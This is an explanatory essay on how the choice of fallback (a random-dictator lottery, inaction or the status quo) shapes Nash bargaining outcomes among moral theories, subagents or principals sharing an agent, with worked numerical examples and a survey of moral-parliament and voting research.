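# Random-dictator, inaction and status-quo fallbacks in bargaining between moral theories, subagents or principals

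## What happens when the parties to a bargain do not agree

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how two or more parties settle on a joint choice when several agreements would benefit all of them but they rank those agreements differently. A standard example is an employer and a trade union negotiating over pay. Every model of this kind must specify what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Economists call this the disagreement point, or more plainly the fallback. It matters even when talks succeed, because each party judges an offer by how much better it is than no agreement.

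For the employer and the union, the fallback is a matter of fact, roughly a strike or a closed factory. Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied the same mathematics to parties whose fallback is much less clear, such as the moral theories a person is undecided between, the parts of a divided mind, and people who share one machine. The usual candidates are a lottery over who decides alone, doing nothing, and keeping things as they are. These can lead to quite different agreements even when the options and preferences are the same.

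### Who the parties are

Suppose a donor with a fixed budget can fund poverty relief or animal welfare. The donor knows what the money would achieve in either case and is unsure only how much animal suffering counts. The most popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC), which means choosing the option with the highest average value across moral theories, with each theory weighted by the donor's credence, or degree of belief, in it. But an average needs a common unit, and it is hard to say how many units of value on one theory equal one unit on another.

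In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) compare an undecided person to a group whose members disagree, except that only the person as a whole can act. Theories of group choice might therefore help. Bargaining theory takes into account how strongly each moral theory favours one act over another, which voting methods based only on rank orders ignore, and it doesn't need a common unit across theories. The parliamentary model, in which imaginary delegates represent the theories, is a loosely related idea. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does better than the bargaining approach.

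In the published version of their paper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) describe the process as bargaining among "different internal parts of the agent", each committed to a different theory. This description makes moral uncertainty similar to a second setting, in which the parties are subagents, or parts of one agent modelled as having their own preferences. For example, one part of a person wants to finish a thesis and another wants to sleep. Economists apply a similar idea to people whose preferences change over time, and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use one framework for both groups and a single decision maker of this kind. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea to artificial systems, on the hypothesis that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents, each with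 its own preferences, behaviours and learning dynamics. If that is right, we need to explain how the subagents combine to produce one course of action, and bargaining is an obvious candidate. It is still a hypothesis, though, and a model that includes subagents can be useful even if nobody has found any.

In the third setting, the parties are principals, meaning actual people or groups. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol that lets AI agents with different owners work together, uses the word "principal" for the person, team or organisation an agent works for and must answer to. Several principals may share one agent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple who buy a domestic robot and two nations deciding whether to jointly deploy one very powerful AI system. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) allows the agent to be anything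 that follows a policy, including a corporation.

These principals need to bargain because many policies are efficient and they have to choose one. A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which Critch and Russell discuss, shows that when the principals share the same beliefs, every such policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. But the theorem does not specify the weights. As Critch points out, "serve player 1 and ignore player 2" is Pareto-optimal, and no two nations would agree to it. If the parties can walk away, the chosen policy has to leave each of them no worse off than walking away would.

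### How the fallback enters the calculation

Most later work starts from the model in John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). The paper illustrates it with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap belongings but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. If they fail to agree, each keeps his own things, which on Nash's figures are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. In the solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and receives things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60, and no other deal has a higher one. If Bill also kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4 and the product 56.

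Nash did not simply assume that the product was the thing to maximise. He derived it from conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, and Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, states them compactly:

- Changing the units in which a party measures utility does not change the agreement.
- If the agreement from a large set of options is still available in a smaller set, it remains the agreement there (with the fallback held fixed).
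- If the situation is symmetrical between the parties, they get equal amounts.
- The agreement is Pareto-optimal.

Only the product rule meets all four conditions. Roth then shows that the last condition can be replaced by the requirement that both parties end up strictly better off than the fallback. The product rule still follows, and efficiency follows from it. The fallback therefore helps determine the rule, as well as setting a minimum for the outcome.

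The symmetry condition treats the parties as equals, which is wrong for a person who has 90% credence in one moral theory and 10% in another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use a weighted version. Write u₁(a) for the utility of option a to party 1, d₁ for party 1's utility at the fallback, and p₁ for party 1's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For two parties, the weighted Nash bargaining solution is the option a that maximises

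(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

among the options that leave neither party below its fallback. With more parties there are more factors. When the parties are moral theories, the weights are the person's credences.

The formula works without a common unit of utility. Doubling all of party 1's utilities, including that of the fallback, multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same option wins. Adding 100 to them all changes nothing, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. The formula also gives the same answer whether a person has credence 0.5 in one theory or 0.3 and 0.2 in two identical copies of it, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

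The utilities here are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. Lotteries also count as options. Critch and Russell make the same assumption about machines, allowing an agent to draw one policy at random at the outset and follow it. With lotteries allowed, the options can be plotted as a solid shape without dents. Its Pareto frontier is the part of the edge where no Pareto improvement is possible, meaning that no change would make at least one party better off and none worse off. The weighted Nash solution always lies on this frontier, and the fallback strongly affects where.

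Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify two ways in which the fallback affects the bargain. First, an agreement is eligible only if no party does worse under it than at the fallback, so a fallback that is good for one party rules out every agreement that party likes less. Second, among the eligible agreements, a party that gains little from agreement has the stronger bargaining position. This is because the product rule multiplies the parties' gains together. Taking one more unit from a small gain reduces it by a large proportion, and only a large proportional increase in another party's gain can make up for that.

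Switching to a different bargaining rule would not remove the dependence on the fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a comparison of game theory with reinforcement learning, describes two alternatives to Nash's rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. Both rules, like Nash's, measure gains from the fallback.

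### Three candidates

The *random-dictator fallback* is a lottery that draws one party, with probability equal to its weight, and carries out that party's favourite option. With two parties of weights p₁ and p₂, party 1's utility at this fallback is p₁ times its utility from its own favourite, plus p₂ times its utility from party 2's favourite. The options, utilities and weights are enough to compute this. The weights set the odds of the draw and also appear as exponents in the Nash formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that if a party has two favourites and another party is not indifferent between them, the lottery is not well defined until someone specifies which one the party with two favourites would pick.

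Under the *inaction fallback*, the agent does nothing or is absent, and each party's fallback utility is the utility it assigns to the resulting world. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list "doing nothing" among the fallbacks they call exogenous, meaning that the utilities of the available options do not determine the fallback. It also depends on what happens when the agent does not act.

The *status-quo fallback* keeps the current state or policy in force until all the parties agree to change it. Applying it also requires knowing what that state or policy is. It differs from inaction whenever the agent is already doing something. For example, a charity that sends a clinic a cheque every month would send the next one under the status-quo fallback but not under inaction. The older literature can blur this distinction, because Roth uses "status quo" for whatever payoffs the parties receive without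 an agreement, which makes every fallback a status quo by definition.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a disagreement point they call anti-utopia, at which every party gets the worst it could get from any available option. Usually no single option is that bad for everyone, so the agent often has no way to bring anti-utopia about.

### Ten units, three agreements

The possible fallbacks can differ widely, even in a small example. Two parties, each with weight one half, share an agent that controls ten units of money. Each party values a unit spent on its own cause at 1 and a unit spent on the other's at 0. Spending everything on party 1's cause gives (10, 0), where the first number is party 1's utility and the second is party 2's. Spending everything on party 2's cause gives (0, 10). A third project gives (−20, 12), which is slightly better for party 2 than funding its own cause but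 much worse for party 1 than inaction. The agent may choose any of these options or any lottery over them. If it does nothing, the result is (0, 0). The current arrangement puts six units into party 1's cause and one into party 2's and leaves three unspent, so the status quo is (6, 1).

The Pareto frontier has two straight segments. From (10, 0) to (0, 10), party 1 loses one unit of utility for every unit party 2 gains. From (0, 10) to (−20, 12), party 1 loses ten units for every unit party 2 gains. Doing nothing and the current state both lie inside the frontier, since each is worse for both parties than some other option.

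Next come the fallbacks. Two of them are already given. For the random dictator, party 1's favourite is (10, 0) and party 2's is (−20, 12), and each has an even chance:

½ × (10, 0) + ½ × (−20, 12) = (5 − 10, 0 + 6) = (−5, 6)

| Fallback | Utilities if talks fail | Part of the frontier still open | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | (−5, 6) | (−5, 10.5) to (4, 6) | (0, 10) |
| Inaction | (0, 0) | (0, 10) to (10, 0) | (5, 5) |
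| Status quo | (6, 1) | (6, 4) to (9, 1) | (7.5, 2.5) |

The third column shows that the fallback can rule options out. An even split, (5, 5), is available only under inaction. Under the status quo, party 1 would get 6 if bargaining failed, which is more than the 5 it would get from the split. The same is true of party 2 under the random dictator.

Where the utilities add up to 10, party 2 gets 10 − x if party 1 gets x. With equal weights, maximising the weighted product of the gains is the same as maximising their plain product, (x − d₁) × (10 − x − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the parties' fallback utilities. The two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each party therefore gets its fallback utility plus half of what is left after both fallback utilities are subtracted from 10.

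With inaction as the fallback, the parties split all 10 units equally, so the agreement is (5, 5) and the product of their gains is 25. With the status quo as the fallback, the parties already have 7 units between them, so they split the remaining 3 and each gains 1.5. The agreement is (7.5, 2.5), and the product of their gains is 2.25. Moving half a unit either way, to (7, 3) or (8, 2), lowers the product to 2.

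With the random dictator, the fallbacks are −5 for party 1 and 6 for party 2, which add up to 1 and leave 9 units to share. An equal split of those units, at (−0.5, 10.5), is not available because this stretch of the frontier ends at (0, 10). The parties agree on that corner, where the product of their gains over their fallbacks is highest, at 5 × 4 = 20. At (1, 9) the product is 6 × 3 = 18. Past the corner, party 1 loses ten units for each unit party 2 gains, and the product falls to 4 × 4.1 = 16.4 at (−1, 10.1). The disastrous project never goes ahead, but party 2's even chance of imposing it lowers party 1's fallback to −5, so party 1 accepts a payoff of 0 as an improvement.

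In the same calculation, a better fallback strengthens a party's position. Unless the agreement is at a corner, raising party 1's fallback by one unit, with everything else fixed, gives party 1 half a unit more in the final agreement and party 2 half a unit less.

### When there is a fact about failure

Bill and Jack's fallback is observable, and nobody has to choose it. Nash assumes that neither of them can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so if they don't agree to swap, Bill still has the book and Jack still has the pen.

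Principals considering sharing a machine are often in a similar position. Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA, the "best alternative to negotiated agreement", for what each side expects to get if the other does not cooperate. For two nations, this could be a pair of rival AI systems built in a hurry, and for the couple it could be two robots working against each other. This is an inaction fallback in the sense that the shared agent never exists, but the world without it contains two competing agents. There is a fact about how each party would fare in that world, even though the party's estimate of it may be badly wrong.

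Once the principals share a system, the facts give less guidance about what happens if they disagree. *MPAC* deals with a related case, in which each principal has its own agent and the agents work on a common task. If Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, no one person has the authority to decide. The principals must agree, follow an arbitration rule they accepted earlier, or go to an arbiter they both recognise, so they have partly chosen the fallback themselves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes a similar point about software, describing the fallback as something "a designer must specify and usually leaves implicit". While people negotiate over whether to build the agent, the fallback can therefore be whatever would happen without an agreement, but in every later dispute it can be one that someone chose.

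The fallback is harder to identify for subagents. A person who cannot decide between working on a thesis and sleeping still does something, perhaps scrolling through a phone until two in the morning, and one could treat that as the observed result of failed bargaining. Whether it is the right fallback depends on how literally one takes the subagents. If they are only a convenient way of describing one person's mixed motives, then the scrolling is just another thing the person did, and no bargain failed.

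When the parties are moral theories, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, talk of bargaining is "only metaphorical" and there is no obvious empirical fact about what would happen without agreement. They conclude that the task is to select a fallback from which bargaining theory gives satisfactory guidance to a morally uncertain person, which means judging the fallback by its results. This need not be circular, because a general rule for choosing the fallback has to serve for every decision the person will face. Someone who picked a rule because it divides the donor's budget well might find that it leads to something appalling in the next case. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no uniquely compelling way to choose a fallback, and they keep their analysis neutral between the candidates as far as they can.

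## The case for a lottery over who decides

The first advantage of the random-dictator fallback over inaction and the status quo is that it needs no facts beyond those already in the Nash formula. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that the lottery is the natural disagreement point because it is "the outcome with no trade". If every theory holds a share of the ballots and none of them makes a deal, each theory casts its ballots for its favourite option, and one ballot drawn at random decides the outcome.

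The lottery doesn't need a common unit of value either. Its value under each theory is an average, on that theory's own scale, over the options that all the theories would pick. A theory's chance of deciding also equals the person's credence in it, however high the stakes are according to that theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any animal, down to the smallest insect, is as bad as killing a human. Under MEC, this theory could come to dominate the decisions of someone who barely believes it. In a lottery, a 1% credence would give it a 1% chance of deciding.

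Splitting a theory into variants does not change its total chance of winning the lottery. Newberry and Ord describe a person with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% credence in egoism. Under the rule "follow the single theory you find most probable", this person would follow egoism, because its 10% is more than the 9% for each utilitarian variant. The lottery gives utilitarianism a 90% chance whether one counts it as one theory or ten.

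Choosing a moral theory by lottery can go wrong if the draw is repeated. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests picking a theory at random, in proportion to credence, and following it until the next draw. A reply to the post illustrates the problem with an analogy. One of two envelopes holds $10 and the other holds fake money, and you are 55% confident about which is which. You pay $1 for an envelope and then get 100 chances to pay another $1 to switch. If you redraw your opinion each time, you will switch just under half the time and spend about $50 to win at most $10. You would have done better to buy even the less likely envelope and keep it. The same can happen with moral theories if each switch involves some small wrong that all of them condemn.

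A person could avoid this by drawing once and sticking with the result. But a more general problem is that a bare draw involves no search for an option that all the theories would prefer to the draw itself. The theories have to bargain to find one.

### From Bostrom's parliament to proportional chances voting

In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support and then vote, and the morally uncertain person does what the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates give way on most issues to win the one they care about most.

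Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc of 90 delegates out of 100 wouldn't need to concede anything. Bostrom therefore added what he calls an extra trick. The delegates act as if the chance of each action equalled its share of the votes, but the parliament always takes the action with the most votes. The delegates' assumption removes the 50% threshold that gives a majority bloc absolute power, and always taking the most popular action avoids the drawbacks of actually randomising. Bostrom presented all this as a metaphor that was not quite literally correct and somewhat underspecified.

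Newberry and Ord turn the first half of the trick into a voting method, which they call proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord also keep the second half of the trick by stipulating that the delegates negotiate and vote expecting this lottery, but that the person then carries out the option with the most votes.

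It is easy to put a number on what the lottery does for a minority. Suppose 51 delegates favour A, 49 favour B, and each side values its favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0. Under majority rule the 51 get A and have no reason to talk. Under the lottery A is worth only 0.51 to them, so they should accept any compromise they value more highly than that. A bloc of 95 delegates would still accept a compromise worth 0.96 to it, because the other five hold a 5% chance of imposing something it values at nothing. Five delegates can't extract much this way, but under majority rule they could extract nothing at all. (A party that wants others harmed could use its share of the odds as well, and less innocently.)

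The voting literature calls a lottery over which voter decides "Random Dictator". Newberry and Ord grant that their method, proportional chances voting, is mathematically similar, since one way to run it is to mix up all the ballots and draw one. They reject the name because it suggests that one voter gets their way entirely. After bargaining, the drawn ballot may well be for a compromise that takes into account what the other delegates want and how many of them there are. The name does fit the random-dictator fallback, which is the result proportional chances voting would give if the delegates never made a deal. The fallback's main use is to give the delegates a reason to want a deal.

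### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord try their method on a diner, Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She splits her credence between four views. Human Welfare counts only human welfare. Vertebrate Welfare also counts pigs but treats clams as negligible, Animal Welfare counts every animal, and No Pork always forbids eating pork. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. The table shows which dishes each view permits.

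| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linguine with clams | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lentil curry | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If Kira follows the view she finds most probable, she orders the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which she gives a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think a parliament with factions of 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, and that MEC would probably select it too. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie, and the ten from Animal Welfare oppose the linguine just as strongly, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. Every vote for a dish raises its chance of being served, so delegates who abhor a dish have a reason to negotiate votes away from it.

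Newberry and Ord say that the example has too little structure for a formal verdict, and the informal one has a problem because Human Welfare ranks the curry last. Under that theory, any lottery that gives the pie or the linguine some chance is better than curry for certain, so its 40 delegates have no reason to agree to the curry if dinner is the only thing on the agenda. They might agree as part of the other kind of deal that Newberry and Ord allow, a trade across motions. One meal makes little difference to Kira's welfare, so the Human Welfare delegates might give up their votes on dinner for a little support on something that matters more to them, such as how much she gives to charities that help people. Without such a trade, or a new dish on the menu, it is hard to see how the curry wins.

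How much goes into one negotiation can matter a great deal, then. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have an example that makes this vivid. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work on reducing extinction risk. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours the work on extinction risk. The other 50% is in a common-sense view that slightly favours the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. The four combinations have these utilities, with the utilitarian figure first:

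| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Help the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as two separate decisions, the Nash bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average is (0, 0). If she treats them as one decision, the random-dictator fallback is an even chance of (10, −10) or (−10, 10), which also averages (0, 0). But now the theories can agree to let two die and fund the work on extinction risk, at (9, 9). Newberry and Ord face the same choice of scale. A single negotiation covering a person's whole life would leave the most room for compromise but would be hopelessly difficult, so they recommend convening the parliament for whichever decisions seem suitable by common sense.

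### What bargaining theory says about the lottery

Jenny's coin flips follow from a general result, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1. If two theories disagree about two options, lotteries between the options are allowed, and the fallback is anti-utopia (the worst available outcome for each theory), then the weighted Nash solution is exactly the random-dictator lottery.

The proof takes a few lines. Put each theory's worst option at 0 and its best at 1, and let q be the chance of theory 1's favourite. Theory 1 then gains q over the fallback and theory 2 gains 1 − q, so the Nash solution maximises

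q^p₁ × (1 − q)^p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives p₁/q = p₂/(1 − q), and since the credences add up to 1, q = p₁. For someone with 75% credence in theory 1, the product is about 0.57 at q = 0.75, against 0.52 at q = 0.9 and 0.50 at q = 0.5.

In this result the lottery is the agreement, not the fallback, so the result doesn't directly show that the lottery makes a good fallback. It does show that the lottery isn't arbitrary, since a standard bargaining rule selects it when no compromise is available. Using the lottery as the fallback also gives the same outcome. With only two options, every lottery between them is on the Pareto frontier, so neither theory can improve on the random-dictator draw except at the other's expense.

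Economists have a related idea, called midpoint domination, for cases where compromise is possible. It goes back to work by Joel Sobel and Hervé Moulin in the early 1980s. It says that a reasonable agreement must give every player at least what they would get on average if a fair draw made one player dictator. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) describes this average, the midpoint, as the natural reference point for players of equal bargaining ability, and remarks that the random dictatorship principle needs amending only because it is inefficient.

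Moulin showed in 1983 that, among rules that give every problem a single answer, only Nash's satisfies both midpoint domination and the condition that removing unchosen options leaves the agreement unchanged. de Clippel replaces the second condition with the requirement that moving the fallback some way towards the agreement should not change the agreement, and again only Nash's rule satisfies both. With more than two players, this result requires a frontier without kinks. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also leaves everyone at least as well off as the draw would in expectation. For unequal parties, Rachmilevitch (2016), in *Weighted randomized dictatorship and the asymmetric Nash solution*, uses a weighted draw to characterise the weighted Nash rule, which is the one that moral uncertainty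 calls for. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, list midpoint domination among five axioms they call "classical and uncontroversial".

de Clippel's theorems support a fair draw as the least that a reasonable agreement should give everyone, but only if each dictator must leave the other players no worse off than a fallback already in place. The theorems don't supply that earlier fallback, so making the draw the fallback still requires choosing one. In the example of two parties sharing ten units of money, the third project is worth −20 to party 1 and 12 to party 2. With inaction as the earlier fallback, neither dictator can choose that project. They pick (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the midpoint, (5, 5), matches the Nash agreement. An unrestricted draw would give party 2 an expected 6, more than the 5 it gets from the agreement. Even when the dictators are restricted,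 Nash's rule can give a player less than the draw would. If the available outcomes are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and lotteries over them, with (0, 0) as the earlier fallback, Nash's rule picks (1, 1) while the midpoint is (1.5, 0.5), so player 1 would prefer the draw.

The LessWrong discussion raises a different worry, that the lottery counts each theory's credence twice. A theory with 90% credence has a 90% chance of being chosen in the fallback lottery and also gets an exponent of 0.9 in the Nash formula. Suppose the available utilities fill a quarter-circle of radius 1, so that each theory's favourite option gives it a utility of 1 and the other theory 0. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the lottery gives the theories expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

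| Fallback | Exponents | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.9 and 0.1 | about (0.95, 0.32) |
| Lottery, (0.9, 0.1) | equal | about (0.96, 0.29) |
| Lottery, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | about (0.99, 0.16) |

Counting the credences in only one place gives much the same result whichever place is chosen, but counting them in both roughly halves what the minority theory gets. One could drop the exponents, but then each theory would contribute one factor to the product, and splitting the majority theory into two copies would give it a second factor and change the agreement. The lottery would lose one of its main advantages. A later comment in the thread points out that if every delegate counts as a separate bargainer, the exponents reappear automatically, since 90 identical delegates contribute 90 identical factors. That may be reason enough to accept the double counting, but the lottery then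 gives small minorities less than it first appears to.

### Making consensus pay

The best-developed evidence that a lottery encourages compromise comes from research on voting. Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*, point out that groups trying to decide by consensus need a rule for what happens when a member blocks, and anyone who likes that result has a reason to block. They propose drawing a random ballot instead. They describe this method as known mostly for a property that Allan Gibbard established in 1977, that it is the only one in which voters never gain by misstating their favourite. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides everything, so voters have no reason to name anything but their favourite. Gibbard's uniqueness result needs a side condition, roughly that an option never wins if everyone prefers some other one. Without that condition,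 other methods also have the property, such as drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Random ballot itself has the property only when used alone, and voters can gain from false reports once the draw is the fallback for a bargain.

In Heitzig and Simmons's method, each voter fills in two ballots, one naming a possible consensus and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a favourite ballot is drawn at random and the option on it wins. They give the example of ten people, six of whom favour the status quo, A, while four favour a motion, B. All ten think an amended motion, C, is almost as good as their favourite. If the fallback when consensus fails is to keep A or take a majority vote, the six can block C and get A. If the fallback is the random draw, blocking C gives them a 60% chance of A and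 a 40% chance of B, which is worse for them than getting C for certain.

An option is a potential consensus if everyone likes it at least as much as the lottery over favourites and someone likes it more. According to the main theorem, whenever one exists, the voting patterns that no group of voters could gain by abandoning together are those in which everyone names the same potential consensus or the whole group randomises between several. The theorem assumes that voters know one another's preferences and can coordinate. If voters can only change their own ballots one at a time, there are many stable patterns in which consensus fails, because one person's switch can't bring it about. We can stipulate that delegates in a moral parliament coordinate, so the assumption is less restrictive there than in a town hall.

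The theorem also doesn't show how often a potential consensus exists. Heitzig and Simmons simulated voters and options as random points in a policy space, and found the option that the most voters preferred to the lottery. They assumed that those voters would cooperate on it, while everyone else kept their share of the odds for their own favourite. With three options and ten voters, the cooperating group averaged between 58% and 76% of the electorate, depending on the model, and achieved only 16% to 33% of the possible improvement in total utility over the lottery. With 24 options and 1,000 voters, the group averaged 79% to 100% and the improvement 64% to 99%. Compromise needs many options, which is a good reason to let delegates propose new ones.

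A random ballot does badly unless voters make deals. Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024), in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, point out that it gives voters no reason to choose a compromise, even when it is everyone's second choice, because moving a ballot from a favourite to a compromise just shifts some of the probability of winning away from the favourite. Voters need a way to make their support conditional on other voters' support, and MaxParC, one of the two methods the paper studies, provides one. A voter who rates an option at 13 approves it if fewer than 13% of voters do not. Each voter's share of the probability then goes to the most widely approved option among those the voter approves. The other method, the Nash Lottery, sets the probabilities by maximising a Nash product of the voters' average ratings, with a rating of zero as the fallback.

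Heitzig and colleagues tested these methods on almost three million simulated decisions. On a scale where 0% is a voter's least preferred option and 100% is the favourite, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality voting and several other common methods, 61% under MaxParC and the Nash Lottery, and 57% under a bare random ballot. The two-ballot consensus method from 2010 also averaged only 57%. Full consensus seems to have been too rare for the fallback's good incentives to make much difference, and partial deals helped more.

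They also ran an experiment with 616 people recruited online, who voted in groups of five on how to share out money. Simulated players filled empty seats in about half the rounds. After eight rounds of plurality voting and eight of MaxParC, 32% chose MaxParC for the final rounds, although it was unfamiliar, more complicated and partly random. Heitzig and colleagues had calculated that 44.8% would choose it if everyone were rational and self-interested. More than two thirds of participants considered MaxParC fair, and average earnings were nearly the same under both methods, at 35.5 points for MaxParC and 36.3 for plurality. Participants who were more likely to be in the majority preferred plurality voting, which suggests that support for the lottery depends largely on how likely people are to be outvoted. People's preferences between voting methods don't settle anything about moral theories,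 however.

### When somebody has to draw the ballot

The obvious objection to a real lottery is that it sometimes picks an option nearly everyone rejects. A theory with 1% credence will win one draw in a hundred, and the person will then do something that may be wrong according to the theories holding the other 99% of their credence. Newberry and Ord concede that the method's virtues may look less compelling after such a draw than before it. They therefore follow Bostrom in letting the delegates expect a lottery but then carrying out the option with the most votes.

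They admit that real members of parliament would eventually see through this, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. A defender of the trick might say that the stipulation is consistent and deceives nobody, because the delegates don't exist. On this reading, the procedure is a coherent calculation in which we first work out how delegates would vote if the lottery were real, then see which option has the most votes.

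When no compromise exists, the trick brings back the majority rule that the lottery was meant to prevent. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, there are only two options and nothing to trade. Theory 1 regards A as vastly worse than B, while theory 2 regards A as a tiny bit better and is slightly more probable. A real lottery would give B almost a 50% chance, but counting votes makes A certain.

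It can also go wrong when there are three options. Suppose Kira's 40 Human Welfare delegates refuse to trade their votes and all back the pie. The 20 No Pork delegates are indifferent between linguine and curry, so Animal Welfare can win them over with a very small concession. (Strictly speaking, the random-dictator draw is undefined until someone specifies how these 20 would vote.) The count is then 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry, and Kira eats the pork pie, which 60 delegates think impermissible. Those 60 would have united behind one of the other dishes if they had known that the largest bloc would win. They see no need to because they believe in the lottery, which would give the pie a 40% chance however they divided their votes.

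The trick may also be unfair, because a theory with 90% of the delegates makes concessions to avoid a 10% risk that it never actually ran. One can reply that the concessions give the minority theory the influence its credence deserves. But then the agreement is justified by the credences, and it is no longer true that each theory accepts it because the alternative would be worse for that theory. Real principals who found out could reasonably complain. The trick can be used with moral theories, and perhaps with subagents if they are only a way of speaking, but hardly with two nations sharing an AI system.

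The alternative is to keep the lottery as a real fallback that the parties know will be used if they don't agree. If they find a compromise they all prefer, no lottery is held. That is reassuring only if they find one often. In simulations by Heitzig and colleagues, MaxParC gave one option a 100% chance of winning in only about 19% of decisions, and the Nash Lottery did so in about 11%, although the most likely option under MaxParC had a 69% chance on average. Delegates who can trade across many issues should do better than voters filling in a form about one. Still, Heitzig and colleagues recommend their methods for frequent decisions that aren't momentous, where bad draws can even out over time, which they can't for a person making a single enormous moral choice.

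As a possible safeguard, Heitzig and Simmons mention striking dangerous options from the fallback unless they have a minimum level of support. With a 5% threshold, the 1% theory could no longer impose something the other theories find appalling. It would also have no bargaining power on that motion unless its favourite had other backers.

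## The case for letting each party act with its own share

Under a lottery, one party makes the whole decision. When the decision is about money or time, the parties can instead divide the resources and each use a portion. The fallback is then the outcome when they all act at once, each with the resources it is entitled to.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, base their account of moral uncertainty, Moral Marketplace Theory, on this fallback. They model each moral theory as an economic agent that owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Each agent can spend its share on anything the person could. The agents make a deal only if all of them prefer it to acting separately, and the Nash bargaining solution determines which deal they make.

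### Splitting a fortune

In a case called Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune. On one theory, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and on the other, she should support local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second. Each theory favors spending its share on its own cause, and neither has anything to offer the other, so they make no trade. Jane gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

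Kaczmarek and colleagues find this answer intuitive and believe that many people agree. They point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy divided its money between "worldviews" in a similar spirit. MEC rarely recommends a split. Suppose each theory considers its own charity five times as good per dollar as the other, on a common scale, and Jane gives d% of her money to deworming. The expected choiceworthiness is

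0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with d, so MEC tells her to give everything to deworming.

The lottery fallback comes closer to the proportional split. If a theory values money in proportion to the amount, a 60% chance of the whole fortune is worth the same to it as 60% of the fortune for certain. But Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, shows that the result changes if a theory is risk-averse. Suppose the theory with 60% credence values a fraction x of the fortune at √x, while the other theory still values money in proportion to the amount. The lottery is worth 0.6 to the risk-averse theory, the same as 36% of the fortune for certain, since √0.36 = 0.6. It will therefore concede a lot to avoid the draw, and the weighted Nash solution gives it only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why risk aversion should reduce a theory's influence.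 If each theory can spend its own share, there is no draw to avoid and the split stays at 60/40.

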